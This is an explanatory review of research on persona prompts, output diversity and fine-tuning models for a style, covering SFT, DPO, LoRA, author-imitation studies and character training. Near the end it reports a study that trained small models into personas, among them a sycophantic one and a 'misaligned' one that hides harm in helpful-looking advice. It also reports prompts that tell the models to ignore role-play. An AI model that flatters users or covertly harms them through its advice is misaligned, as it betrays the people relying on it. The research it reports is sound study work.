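| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
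| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matches people on all three measures of spread: coverage, clustering and complexity. Seven of the eight are more clustered and much less complex than the human sample. Qwen3-4B covers most of the range of human answers, but with only half the complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her scores very well on clustering and complexity but poorly on coverage, because its answers are varied but almost none are near those of real people. Answers chosen partly at random could produce the same pattern, and the model's low fidelity is some evidence for this explanation.

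When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the coverage and complexity of the simulated populations grew only slowly and stayed far below the human level.

But the prompts may cause part of the clustering. People's extraversion varies continuously, while the personas had only three levels. A model that takes "high extraversion" literally will respond in much the same way for every persona with that label.

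The same labels complicate the finding about fidelity. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap of at least 7.7. A model can keep "high" personas above "low" ones by pushing both groups to the ends of the scale, which produces caricatures. The researchers note that groups of people usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.5, but it is fairer to compare the personas with people sorted by the trait itself. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap is normal, but Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still greatly exaggerated.

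### The same personas in prose

The self-introductions are the best evidence about style. Each model wrote three for every persona, and the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that the persona accounts for, for seven features of the text, including length, variety of vocabulary, hedging and emotion words. On average, this share ranged from 17 percent (MiniMax-M2-Her) to 51 percent (Qwen3-4B), and it was about a third or less in six of the eight models.

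Different personas therefore produce larger differences in prose than chance would explain, which meets the first condition of the variety claim. In most models, however, most of the variation comes from rerunning the same prompt.

Stable differences can also occur within a rigid template. In Qwen3-4B, which had the highest correlation, 13.6 percent of the sampled introductions opened with the same sentence pattern. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the same eleven steps, from a greeting through hobbies and moral principles to a closing recap. The models left out much of what the prompts contained. Across all eight models, 89 percent of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86 percent the country, but only 30 percent mentioned age and 23 percent social class. The researchers searched for keywords, so they would have missed a persona who conveyed class by describing a neighbourhood.

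The moral dilemmas provide little evidence about the effect of roles. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas, and politics explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's ratings. But the prompt told the model to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which may have encouraged it to ignore the persona.

### Training for role-play

Extra training on role-play narrowed the range in two comparisons, although it might be expected to widen it. SFT on dialogue from literary characters, which turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, reduced coverage on the questionnaire from 0.47 to 0.16. The trained model answered 3, the neutral option, 83.7 percent of the time. Similar training on Qwen3-32B reduced coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, trained with SFT and then RL, gave more complex answers, but its coverage was 0.38.

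The result for prose is less clear. After SFT on characters, the persona accounted for less of the variation in style; its share fell from 33 to 28 percent in the Llama model and from 34 to 23 percent in the Qwen model. But the writing did not consistently become more uniform, as the complexity of the self-introductions rose in the Llama model and fell slightly in the Qwen model. A model that answers 3 to nearly everything may also have become worse at filling in questionnaires, which is a different fault from a lack of variety.

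*The Chameleon's Limit* includes no proprietary frontier models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and most of its models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Greater size alone seems unlikely to help, since the trait gap grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. The study also excludes base models, which have had no post-training, because they cannot reliably follow a persona prompt. It therefore cannot show how much of the collapse comes from post-training in general.

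### More detail, less difference

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared base models with post-trained ones. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. At each stage the models answered questions on topics such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged each model's internal activations over its answers and measured the distance between the averages for different personas.

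With more detail, the average distance between people in the post-trained Qwen-72B fell from 14.38 to 5.90, a drop of 59 percent, even though more detail should make people easier to tell apart. In the corresponding base model, the distance fell by only about 35 percent. For Llama-3.2-90B, the drops were 55 percent after post-training and 29 percent before. Post-training seems to make the drop larger without being its only cause. Longer descriptions of the same attributes did not steadily reduce the distance, so prompt length does not fully explain the effect either. These distances mix style with content, though, and a reader might not notice the difference between 14 and 6.

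The choice of attributes mattered as well as their number. Combinations such as education and gender kept personas distinct, while adding political identity or income often made them more alike. On practical predictions, such as whether a company's social media post would be popular, personas with only an age and a gender were 61.8 percent accurate on average. Detailed customer profiles written by experts were 50.7 percent accurate, close to chance.

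Other evidence is more favorable to personas. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave six models personas based on real participants in four surveys from the United States and Germany. For each survey, they chose ten questions on which people disagreed most and ten on which they disagreed least. Personas helped the models match the overall spread of human answers on the contested questions but made the match worse on the questions where people agreed. A model's default answer tends to be the majority view, which closely matches human answers when almost everyone agrees but matches them poorly when opinion is split.

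These findings are compatible, because Fröhling and colleagues used only five attributes and chose them separately for each question. A few relevant facts can distinguish personas that a long list of miscellaneous facts would blur together. Choosing the five attributes that correlated most strongly with people's answers in the survey data worked best, and asking the model to choose them worked less well. Their test is also easier, since a model can get the overall spread of answers right while giving the wrong answer for many individuals. The study concerns opinions, so it supports using personas in surveys more than it supports the claim about style.

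### Repetition without any role

Some of this sameness may have little to do with roles. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar replies to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes this. Its re-analysis, which included labelling what each metaphor compares time to, did not find just two clusters. It also objects to measuring similarity against replies to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Part of the effect remains even after allowing for this objection. The re-analysis does not settle whether the "hivemind" is real, but it shows that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity, which weakens the original conclusion that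 the remedy has to come from training.

Post-trained models may repeat themselves because people who rate replies tend to prefer those to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that training on such preferences rewards conventional text, and that collecting more of them does not remove the bias. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes preference training as concentrating probability on a narrow set of replies. SFT does not inherently narrow output in this way. In the first paper's experiments, some models were too varied to begin with, and SFT could raise or lower diversity towards the target. The narrowing of the two CoSER models may therefore reflect their data more than SFT as a method.

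Verbalized sampling, a prompting technique from 2025, is meant to avoid this bias without training. The user asks for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a way of avoiding the single most typical reply. In tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or somewhat worse, so the probabilities may not be what helps.

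The same idea applies to simulated populations. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how a population would choose between options. One asks the model directly what share of people would pick each option. The other has the model play many separate characters and pools their choices. The second method lost much of the variety. In scenarios about food preferences, an average of 96 percent of the characters picked the same option. Evidently, a model can describe a range of tastes that it does not produce when it plays people one at a time.

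### Choosing personas for variety

Even if randomly chosen personas overlap, a deliberately chosen set might not. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of five personas that differed from one another as much as possible. One method selected them from an existing pool by maximising the distance between the two most similar members. The other had a model repeatedly rewrite personas to make them less like any others, then selected five from the enlarged pool. Neither method measured the replies the personas would produce.

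Gemma-4-31B then used the personas to suggest uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. Its ideas scored 1.42 on a measure of spread with no persona, 1.54 with random personas and 2.53 with the rewritten ones. Their usefulness score fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08. On general open-ended requests, the effective number of distinct replies rose from 1.39 with no persona to 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with the rewritten ones.

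It is less certain whether greater distance between personas caused these gains. Across 14 sets, the correlation between distance and the spread of ideas was 0.40 on the tin-can task (90 percent interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on the open-ended requests (0.12 to 0.81). In all 12 matched comparisons, however, selecting personas for distance gave more varied replies than selecting them to represent the pool.

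On the tin-can task, an ordinary prompt encouraging creativity scored about 5.2 for spread without any personas, twice the score of the best persona set. Adding the rewritten personas raised this to 6.11. These gains came with a drop in usefulness, to about 3.4. Moon and colleagues measured ideas, and nobody has run the equivalent comparison for style, between a hundred carefully chosen roles and a hundred plain style instructions.

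## How much training it takes to instil a style

A style instruction or role prompt has to accompany every request. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each token is, so the style can appear without being requested. How much training this takes depends heavily on the style. A hundred short answers can be enough to teach a plain conversational tone, while experiments in imitating individual novelists have used whole books.

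### What SFT and DPO do to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a set of example replies more probable. For each example, training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target:

SFT loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example reply, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on the prompt and the earlier reply tokens. The sum Σ runs over every token in the reply, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss would be zero if every token had a probability of 1.

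Suppose a customer asks the appliance retailer's model, "Why won't my washing machine drain?" and the example reply is "Blocked filter." If each word and the full stop count as one token each, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole reply is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. The loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.22.

The first probability is low because the model tends to open with chatty phrases, giving "Great" (as in "Great question!") a probability of 0.6. Training raises the score of each example token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its probability. At the first word, the upward push on "Blocked" is therefore 0.9 and the downward push on "Great" is 0.6. The upward push is only 0.5 at "filter" and 0.2 at the full stop, so training acts most strongly where the curt and chatty replies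 diverge. If the three probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 1.02.

SFT never uses the chatty reply, which becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both replies:

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y⁺ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁺ | x)) − ln(p(y⁻ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁻ | x))])

The preferred reply is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The model being trained assigns a whole reply the probability p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it p₀. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the value of β.

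Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the curt reply from 0.04 to 0.08 and halves the probability of the chatty one from 0.02 to 0.01. The expression in square brackets is then ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39. With β = 1, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. A small β therefore lets the model move further from where it started.

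The loss would also be 0.22 with β = 1 if the probability of the curt reply fell from 0.04 to 0.02 and that of the chatty one from 0.02 to 0.0025. Lambert points out this problem, in which both replies become less likely and some third kind of reply becomes more likely.

Either method can update every weight, but developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds the product BA to a large table of weights W, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. A company can therefore store one model and a small adapter for each style.

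### The claim that alignment is superficial

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into a good assistant. Many researchers at the time thought it took tens of thousands or more.

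"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, people rated the model's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. The model also did better than one trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples. In a separate test, a smaller model scored half a point lower on a six-point scale when its Stack Exchange training answers were not filtered for quality and style.

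Those ratings measured which reply people preferred, so they are only indirect evidence about style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured format separately from ability in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained models on up to 7,500 school maths problems whose solutions were always laid out as smaller questions and answers, then a dividing mark, then the final answer. GPT-4o then sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy rose roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples.

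The same study shows that style can easily be mistaken for ability. A model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7 percent of the maths problems, compared with 46.5 percent for a model trained on 1,000 maths solutions. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it rated the LIMA-trained model's answer better 84.4 percent of the time and the other model's better less than 1 percent of the time.

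The narrow part of the hypothesis has therefore held up better than the broad part. A model can learn a standard format from about a hundred examples, but post-training can also improve its reasoning. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that some supporters cite how few examples a model needs, others cite how few weights have to change, and others argue that prompting alone can be enough. Critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving almost at once.

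*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) suggests why so little data can instil a style. It isolates the simple part of what alignment adds and finds that this part mostly affects words that organise a reply, such as "To" at the start and "Therefore" before a conclusion. Most of the effect is in the first few positions of the reply. As in the "Blocked filter" example, changing the opening can change the rest of the reply.

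A fixed layout is an easy style to learn, though, so the 100-example result does not show that a model can learn irony or a particular writer's voice from as few examples.

### A conversational tone from 100 examples

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tested something closer to tone. They wanted answers that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. They work at Restack, which sells software for running such models, and the paper ends by recommending Restack's product.

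Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, then rephrased each answer in a conversational tone. The researchers kept an answer only if its Flesch reading-ease score was at least 75, and gave Gemini a few attempts to reach it. They trained two OpenAI models and, using LoRA, a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 to 9,000 of these question-answer pairs. They counted a reply to a new question as conversational if its Flesch score was at least 60.

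The table gives the percentage of replies that passed. The two Llama rows use adapters of the same size but differ in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and in the numerical precision of the frozen weights.

| Model | Untrained | 100 examples | 1,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 90.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
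| Llama 1B, high learning rate, 8-bit weights | 21.6 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama 1B, low learning rate, 16-bit weights | 32.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 50.8 |

With suitable settings, 100 examples were enough, and going from 1,000 to 9,000 added about one percentage point. Half of the replies still fell below the threshold after training on 9,000 examples when the settings were unsuitable. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90 percent with 100 examples, but only 3 of their 18 settings for the small Llama model did. All three combined 8-bit weights with the highest learning rate. They suggest that the coarser rounding of 8-bit weights adds helpful noise, but did not test this.

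Runs with more examples also updated the model more times. Every run went through its data five times in batches of 32, so 100 examples produced about 16 updates and 9,000 produced about 1,400. At a low learning rate, 16 updates can barely change the model, however good the examples are. The gain from more data may therefore be partly due to the extra updates.

The bigger weakness is that the study used the reading-ease score, which ignores tone, both to select the training data and to define success. In one published example, GPT-4.1 mini's reply before fine-tuning scores 43 and says that an automated software pipeline "helps software teams deliver code faster and more reliably". The fine-tuned model's reply scores 75 and calls the pipeline "pretty handy". The second reply sounds more like speech, but the paper reports no judgments of the replies by listeners or readers.

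Fine-tuning also beat only a weak prompt, which asked for a conversational tone, one to four sentences and a reading-ease score above 60, but gave no example answers. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can reliably shift this score in small models. The paper's title overstates this result, because a better prompt or a more capable model might have closed much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

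### Imitating fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied a much harder kind of style and used human readers. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

Twenty-eight expert writers, mostly from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the scene to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each produced 50 of the 150 prompted AI excerpts.

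For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o:

1. They bought the author's books and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They trained the copy to write the original passage when given that description, the author's name and a target length.

The description supplies the events, so the model mainly has to learn how the author would word them. The researchers left the test passage out of the training data, had each fine-tuned model write one excerpt, and paired that excerpt with each of the three human imitations.

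The 28 experts and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Experts never judged their own work. When judging fidelity to the author's style, readers also saw the original passage. In the table, odds ratios above 1 favour the AI excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, fidelity to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
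| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, fidelity to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios divide the odds that experts chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio of 0.16 means they chose the prompted excerpt about 29 percent of the time, and 8.16 means they chose the fine-tuned one about 74 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for 8.16 runs from 4.69 to 14.2, so the experts clearly preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, though the size of that preference is uncertain.

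The experts' judgment of fidelity deserves more weight than the general readers'. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the prompted excerpts was 0.58 among experts and 0.10 among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave in the same experiment, with a smaller lay group. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

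Part of the improvement came from losing the default assistant's habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among experts, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between a high detector score and a lower preference for the prompted excerpts. After fine-tuning, that share was close to zero. A writer's voice depends partly on which phrases the writer avoids, so the prompted models may have failed largely because they kept using their own habitual phrases.

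### What the author study leaves open

The study used only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so it provides little evidence of how consistently any one model would keep to its author's style. The researchers regenerated excerpts that copied the author's text or left out required content, which they describe as rare. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned output, so the result reflects light editing as well as fine-tuning.

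Readers preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to the human imitations on fidelity for 29 of the 30 authors. But this result pools both groups of readers, and general readers supplied 21 of the 24 judgments on each pair. Readers never compared a fine-tuned excerpt directly with a prompted one.

A prompted model was given 20 passages, whereas a fine-tuned one was trained on all the author's available books, from 2 by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. Within that range, the amount of text made almost no difference to readers' preferences. But even two books contain far more text than 20 passages, so it is unclear how much of any benefit comes from changing the weights and how much from having more examples. Fine-tuning on only the 20 passages or putting a whole book in the prompt would help to separate the two.

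The prompted models also date from 2024, and current ones may imitate an author much better. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, a newer but small model, which wrote paper titles, news headlines and tweets in the style of particular people. Its output shared more words with each person's own text after SFT on their past writing than when the prompt contained five samples (0.321 against 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1). This fits the earlier result, but shared words are a crude measure of style, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model don't show what a leading model can do with a good prompt.

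Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The quiz measured preference, though, and readers can enjoy a passage that doesn't resemble the author it is supposed to imitate.

### How much text an author's style takes

An older experiment compares prompting and fine-tuning with smaller amounts of text. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B on the writing of ten authors, including Jane Austen, P. G. Wodehouse and Virginia Woolf. They then used a classifier to identify which author each generated passage was meant to imitate. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

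| Method | Tokens of the author's text | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name and an instruction (chat version of the model) | 0 | 26% |
| 5 excerpts in the prompt | 1,280 | 69% |
| 10 excerpts in the prompt | 2,560 | 68% |
| Fine-tuning | 4,000 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning | 28,000 | 44% |
| Fine-tuning | 56,000 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | 80,000 | 88% |

With little text, prompting worked far better than fine-tuning. Five excerpts in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on more than 20 times as much text. Fine-tuning overtook prompting between 28,000 and 56,000 tokens of training text, and even 56,000 tokens is shorter than a typical novel. Doubling the number of excerpts in the prompt did not help, although it might help a newer model that handles long prompts better.

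These thresholds are specific to the set-up. All the fine-tuned models went through their text three times, so those with less text also received fewer updates, as in the Restack experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off with paper titles. Their results improved with the total number of examples processed, counting repeats, and they saw no difference between a few examples repeated often and more examples repeated less. More repetition might therefore have made some of Liu and colleagues' smaller runs succeed, though a model trained on the same 4,000 tokens often enough may memorise them.

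Some of the apparent success came from characters' names, such as Jeeves, because the classifier responded to these as well as to style. When the researchers stopped the model from learning the names, the share of passages identified as Austen's fell from 100 to 76 percent, and the share identified as Wodehouse's from 100 to 90 percent.

Even so, an author's voice takes much more training than a general tone. The sample answer that Marquardt and Brule print has about 50 words. If that is typical, their 100 examples contained about 5,000 words, which is more text than the 4,000 tokens that taught Llama-2 almost nothing recognisable about an author. The two measures differ, and the Restack models had already had assistant training. But it makes sense that a plain conversational tone needs less training, because the models can already write that way and training only has to make it the default.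 An author's voice involves many small preferences, and a few pages may not show them all.

Training on an author's prose also produces a model that continues text in the author's style but struggles to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues addressed this by combining two adapters, one trained on Woolf and one on LIMA's examples. On creative writing prompts, the combined model scored 0.70 for similarity to Woolf, compared with 0.57 for the LIMA adapter alone. Both adapters had an effect, but the combined score was well below that of the style adapters alone, which averaged 0.95 on different prompts.

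### When the prompt becomes redundant

Fine-tuning is often used together with a prompt. Restack's fine-tuned models still received a sentence asking for a conversational tone, and the copies of GPT-4o trained on an author's writing still received that author's name. Neither study shows what would have happened without those instructions.

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three large open-weight models on transcripts of public meetings from a Washington appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand council. The full prompt contained a profile of the speaker, sample remarks, statistics such as how often the speaker asks questions, and details of the meeting. They systematically removed parts of this prompt. For each speaker, a classifier judged whether each generated remark could be that person's.

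Before fine-tuning, removing the profile or the whole prompt sharply reduced the share of convincing remarks, and the models often wrote generic summaries instead. After fine-tuning, the prompt had much less effect, and a short one often worked better than a long one.

With the full prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of convincing remarks from 38 to 58 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 26 to 51 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. It did less to make speakers distinguishable. A second classifier, choosing among all the speakers, picked the right one for 28 percent of the fine-tuned Llama model's remarks, up from 20 percent. Much of what the models learned may be how people generally talk at such meetings. Both classifiers can also use what a speaker says, such as a judge's legal questions, so these gains don't reflect style alone.

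### Changing style without fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mainly shifts the probabilities of certain tokens, it should be possible to shift them directly. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method they call weightless fine-tuning, which starts from the same pushes on tokens as SFT, such as +0.9 for "Blocked" and −0.6 for "Great", but does not change the weights.

The method runs the model ten times on both the author's past writing and the new prompt, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, to work out how a correction to the first text should affect predictions for the second. If the predictions for the two texts tend to rise and fall together, a correction to the first also applies to the second. The method then adds these corrections to the token scores as the model writes.

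On Qwen3-8B, the new method's outputs had an average word overlap of 0.335 with the person's real text, slightly above the 0.321 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On paper titles, the method needed less than 7 percent of the computation for comparable results. Two people compared 50 pairs of outputs for style and on average preferred the new method in 31, too few to establish that it is better. The tests covered only short texts, and a title may match because of its subject as much as its style.

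Other methods work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading and writing. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, ran a model on 10,000 requests, with and without a system prompt asking for a certain style. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, r, which they scale to a length of 1. Ordinary activation steering would add this direction while the model runs. Xu and Sheng build the change into the weights instead:

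W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

W is a table of weights that produces part of the model's activations, and W′ is the edited version. The term r rᵀ W gives the part of W's output that points along r, and α sets how much of it to add. With α = 1.2, that part becomes 2.2 times as large and the rest of the output stays the same.

They compared this edit with prompts and DPO on Llama-3-8B, averaging results over eight styles, including happy, sad, concise, poetic and French. DPO used 10,000 training samples for each style. GPT-4o judged whether each reply had the style and rated its overall quality out of 10.

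| Method | Replies in the style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| DPO | 82% | 7.71 |
| Edit | 95% | 7.13 |
| Edit, then DPO | 96% | 7.95 |

Xu and Sheng write that their edit achieves much higher adherence than system prompts, but in their own figures the prompts are slightly ahead. The prompts also beat DPO by 17 percentage points, whereas in Restack fine-tuning beat prompting. The judge was lenient, as it was told to answer "no" only if the style was clearly missing, and a reply in French is easy to recognise. Still, a prompt seems to be enough for a style that a few words can describe. Training helps more when the style is hard to describe, as with a novelist's voice, or when the target is as specific as a readability score.

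The edit did better than prompts at mixing styles. Prompts succeeded 75 percent of the time, while adding two directions succeeded 95 percent of the time for pessimistic and poetic replies and 92 percent for poetic replies with emoji. But the method obtains each direction from a prompt that already produces the style, so it is of little use when no prompt does. It also could not reproduce the kind of detailed character that developers instil through character training. When Xu and Sheng tried to create a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the replies were inconsistent and showed less expertise than those from an ordinary role prompt.

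## Whether a trained style holds when the conversation pulls against it

A role prompt makes a model play a character, whereas fine-tuning for a style aims to change its default persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compare this to the difference between an actor's behaviour on stage and off it. Telling a sarcastic model to stop acting should bring back the ordinary assistant if training only taught it to perform sarcasm, but the model should stay sarcastic if sarcasm has become its default.

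### How developers describe a character

Companies call this kind of fine-tuning character training. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3, and Lambert quotes the company's aim of giving the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic now publishes a long description of the character, values and behaviour it intends for its models in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Claude also uses the document to write training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

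OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it did so because the form of a reply should follow each user's preferences, language and culture. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that the cuts also reduced the passages on loving humanity and being curious, which are more than matters of style.

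A model that changes its tone to suit a user is working as intended under OpenAI's policy, but the appliance retailer might count the same change as a failure.

### Training a character in three steps

AI companies do not disclose the full details of their character training, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They took Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, already trained as ordinary assistants, and trained them to adopt eleven personas. Eight mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three involve values more directly. "Loving" is gentle and supportive, "flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and "misaligned" hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

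For each model and persona, the method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One line for the humorous persona is "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then makes the in-character replies more likely relative to the small model's ordinary ones.
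3. The resulting model writes about itself. It gives 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing both sides in character. SFT then trains it on these 12,000 texts.

The researchers call the last step introspection, and it is meant to supply details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama model, for instance, expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied than the self-descriptions. In one, two copies of a sarcastic model had a very detailed discussion about watching paint dry.

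### Telling the model to stop acting

To test whether the personas had become the default, Maiya and colleagues collected replies to 500 prompts that they had not used in training. They then repeated the prompts with eight different instructions to break character, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier, trained on replies to the prompts without these instructions, had to identify which of the eleven personas each reply expressed. Its performance is given as an F1 score:

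F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of replies labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model. Recall is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that the classifier labelled sarcastic. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, F1 is 0.85. Guessing at random among eleven personas would give an F1 of about 0.09.

The researchers ran the same test on models that had not been trained on the persona but received it through a system prompt or activation steering. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering maintained the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the three models, and adding the introspection step improved on DPO alone.

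The prompted models failed partly because they obeyed the user, who told them to drop a role. The fine-tuned models had no role in their instructions, so their result is good evidence that their default style had changed. It does not show how a sarcastic model would respond if a grieving customer asked it to be kind.

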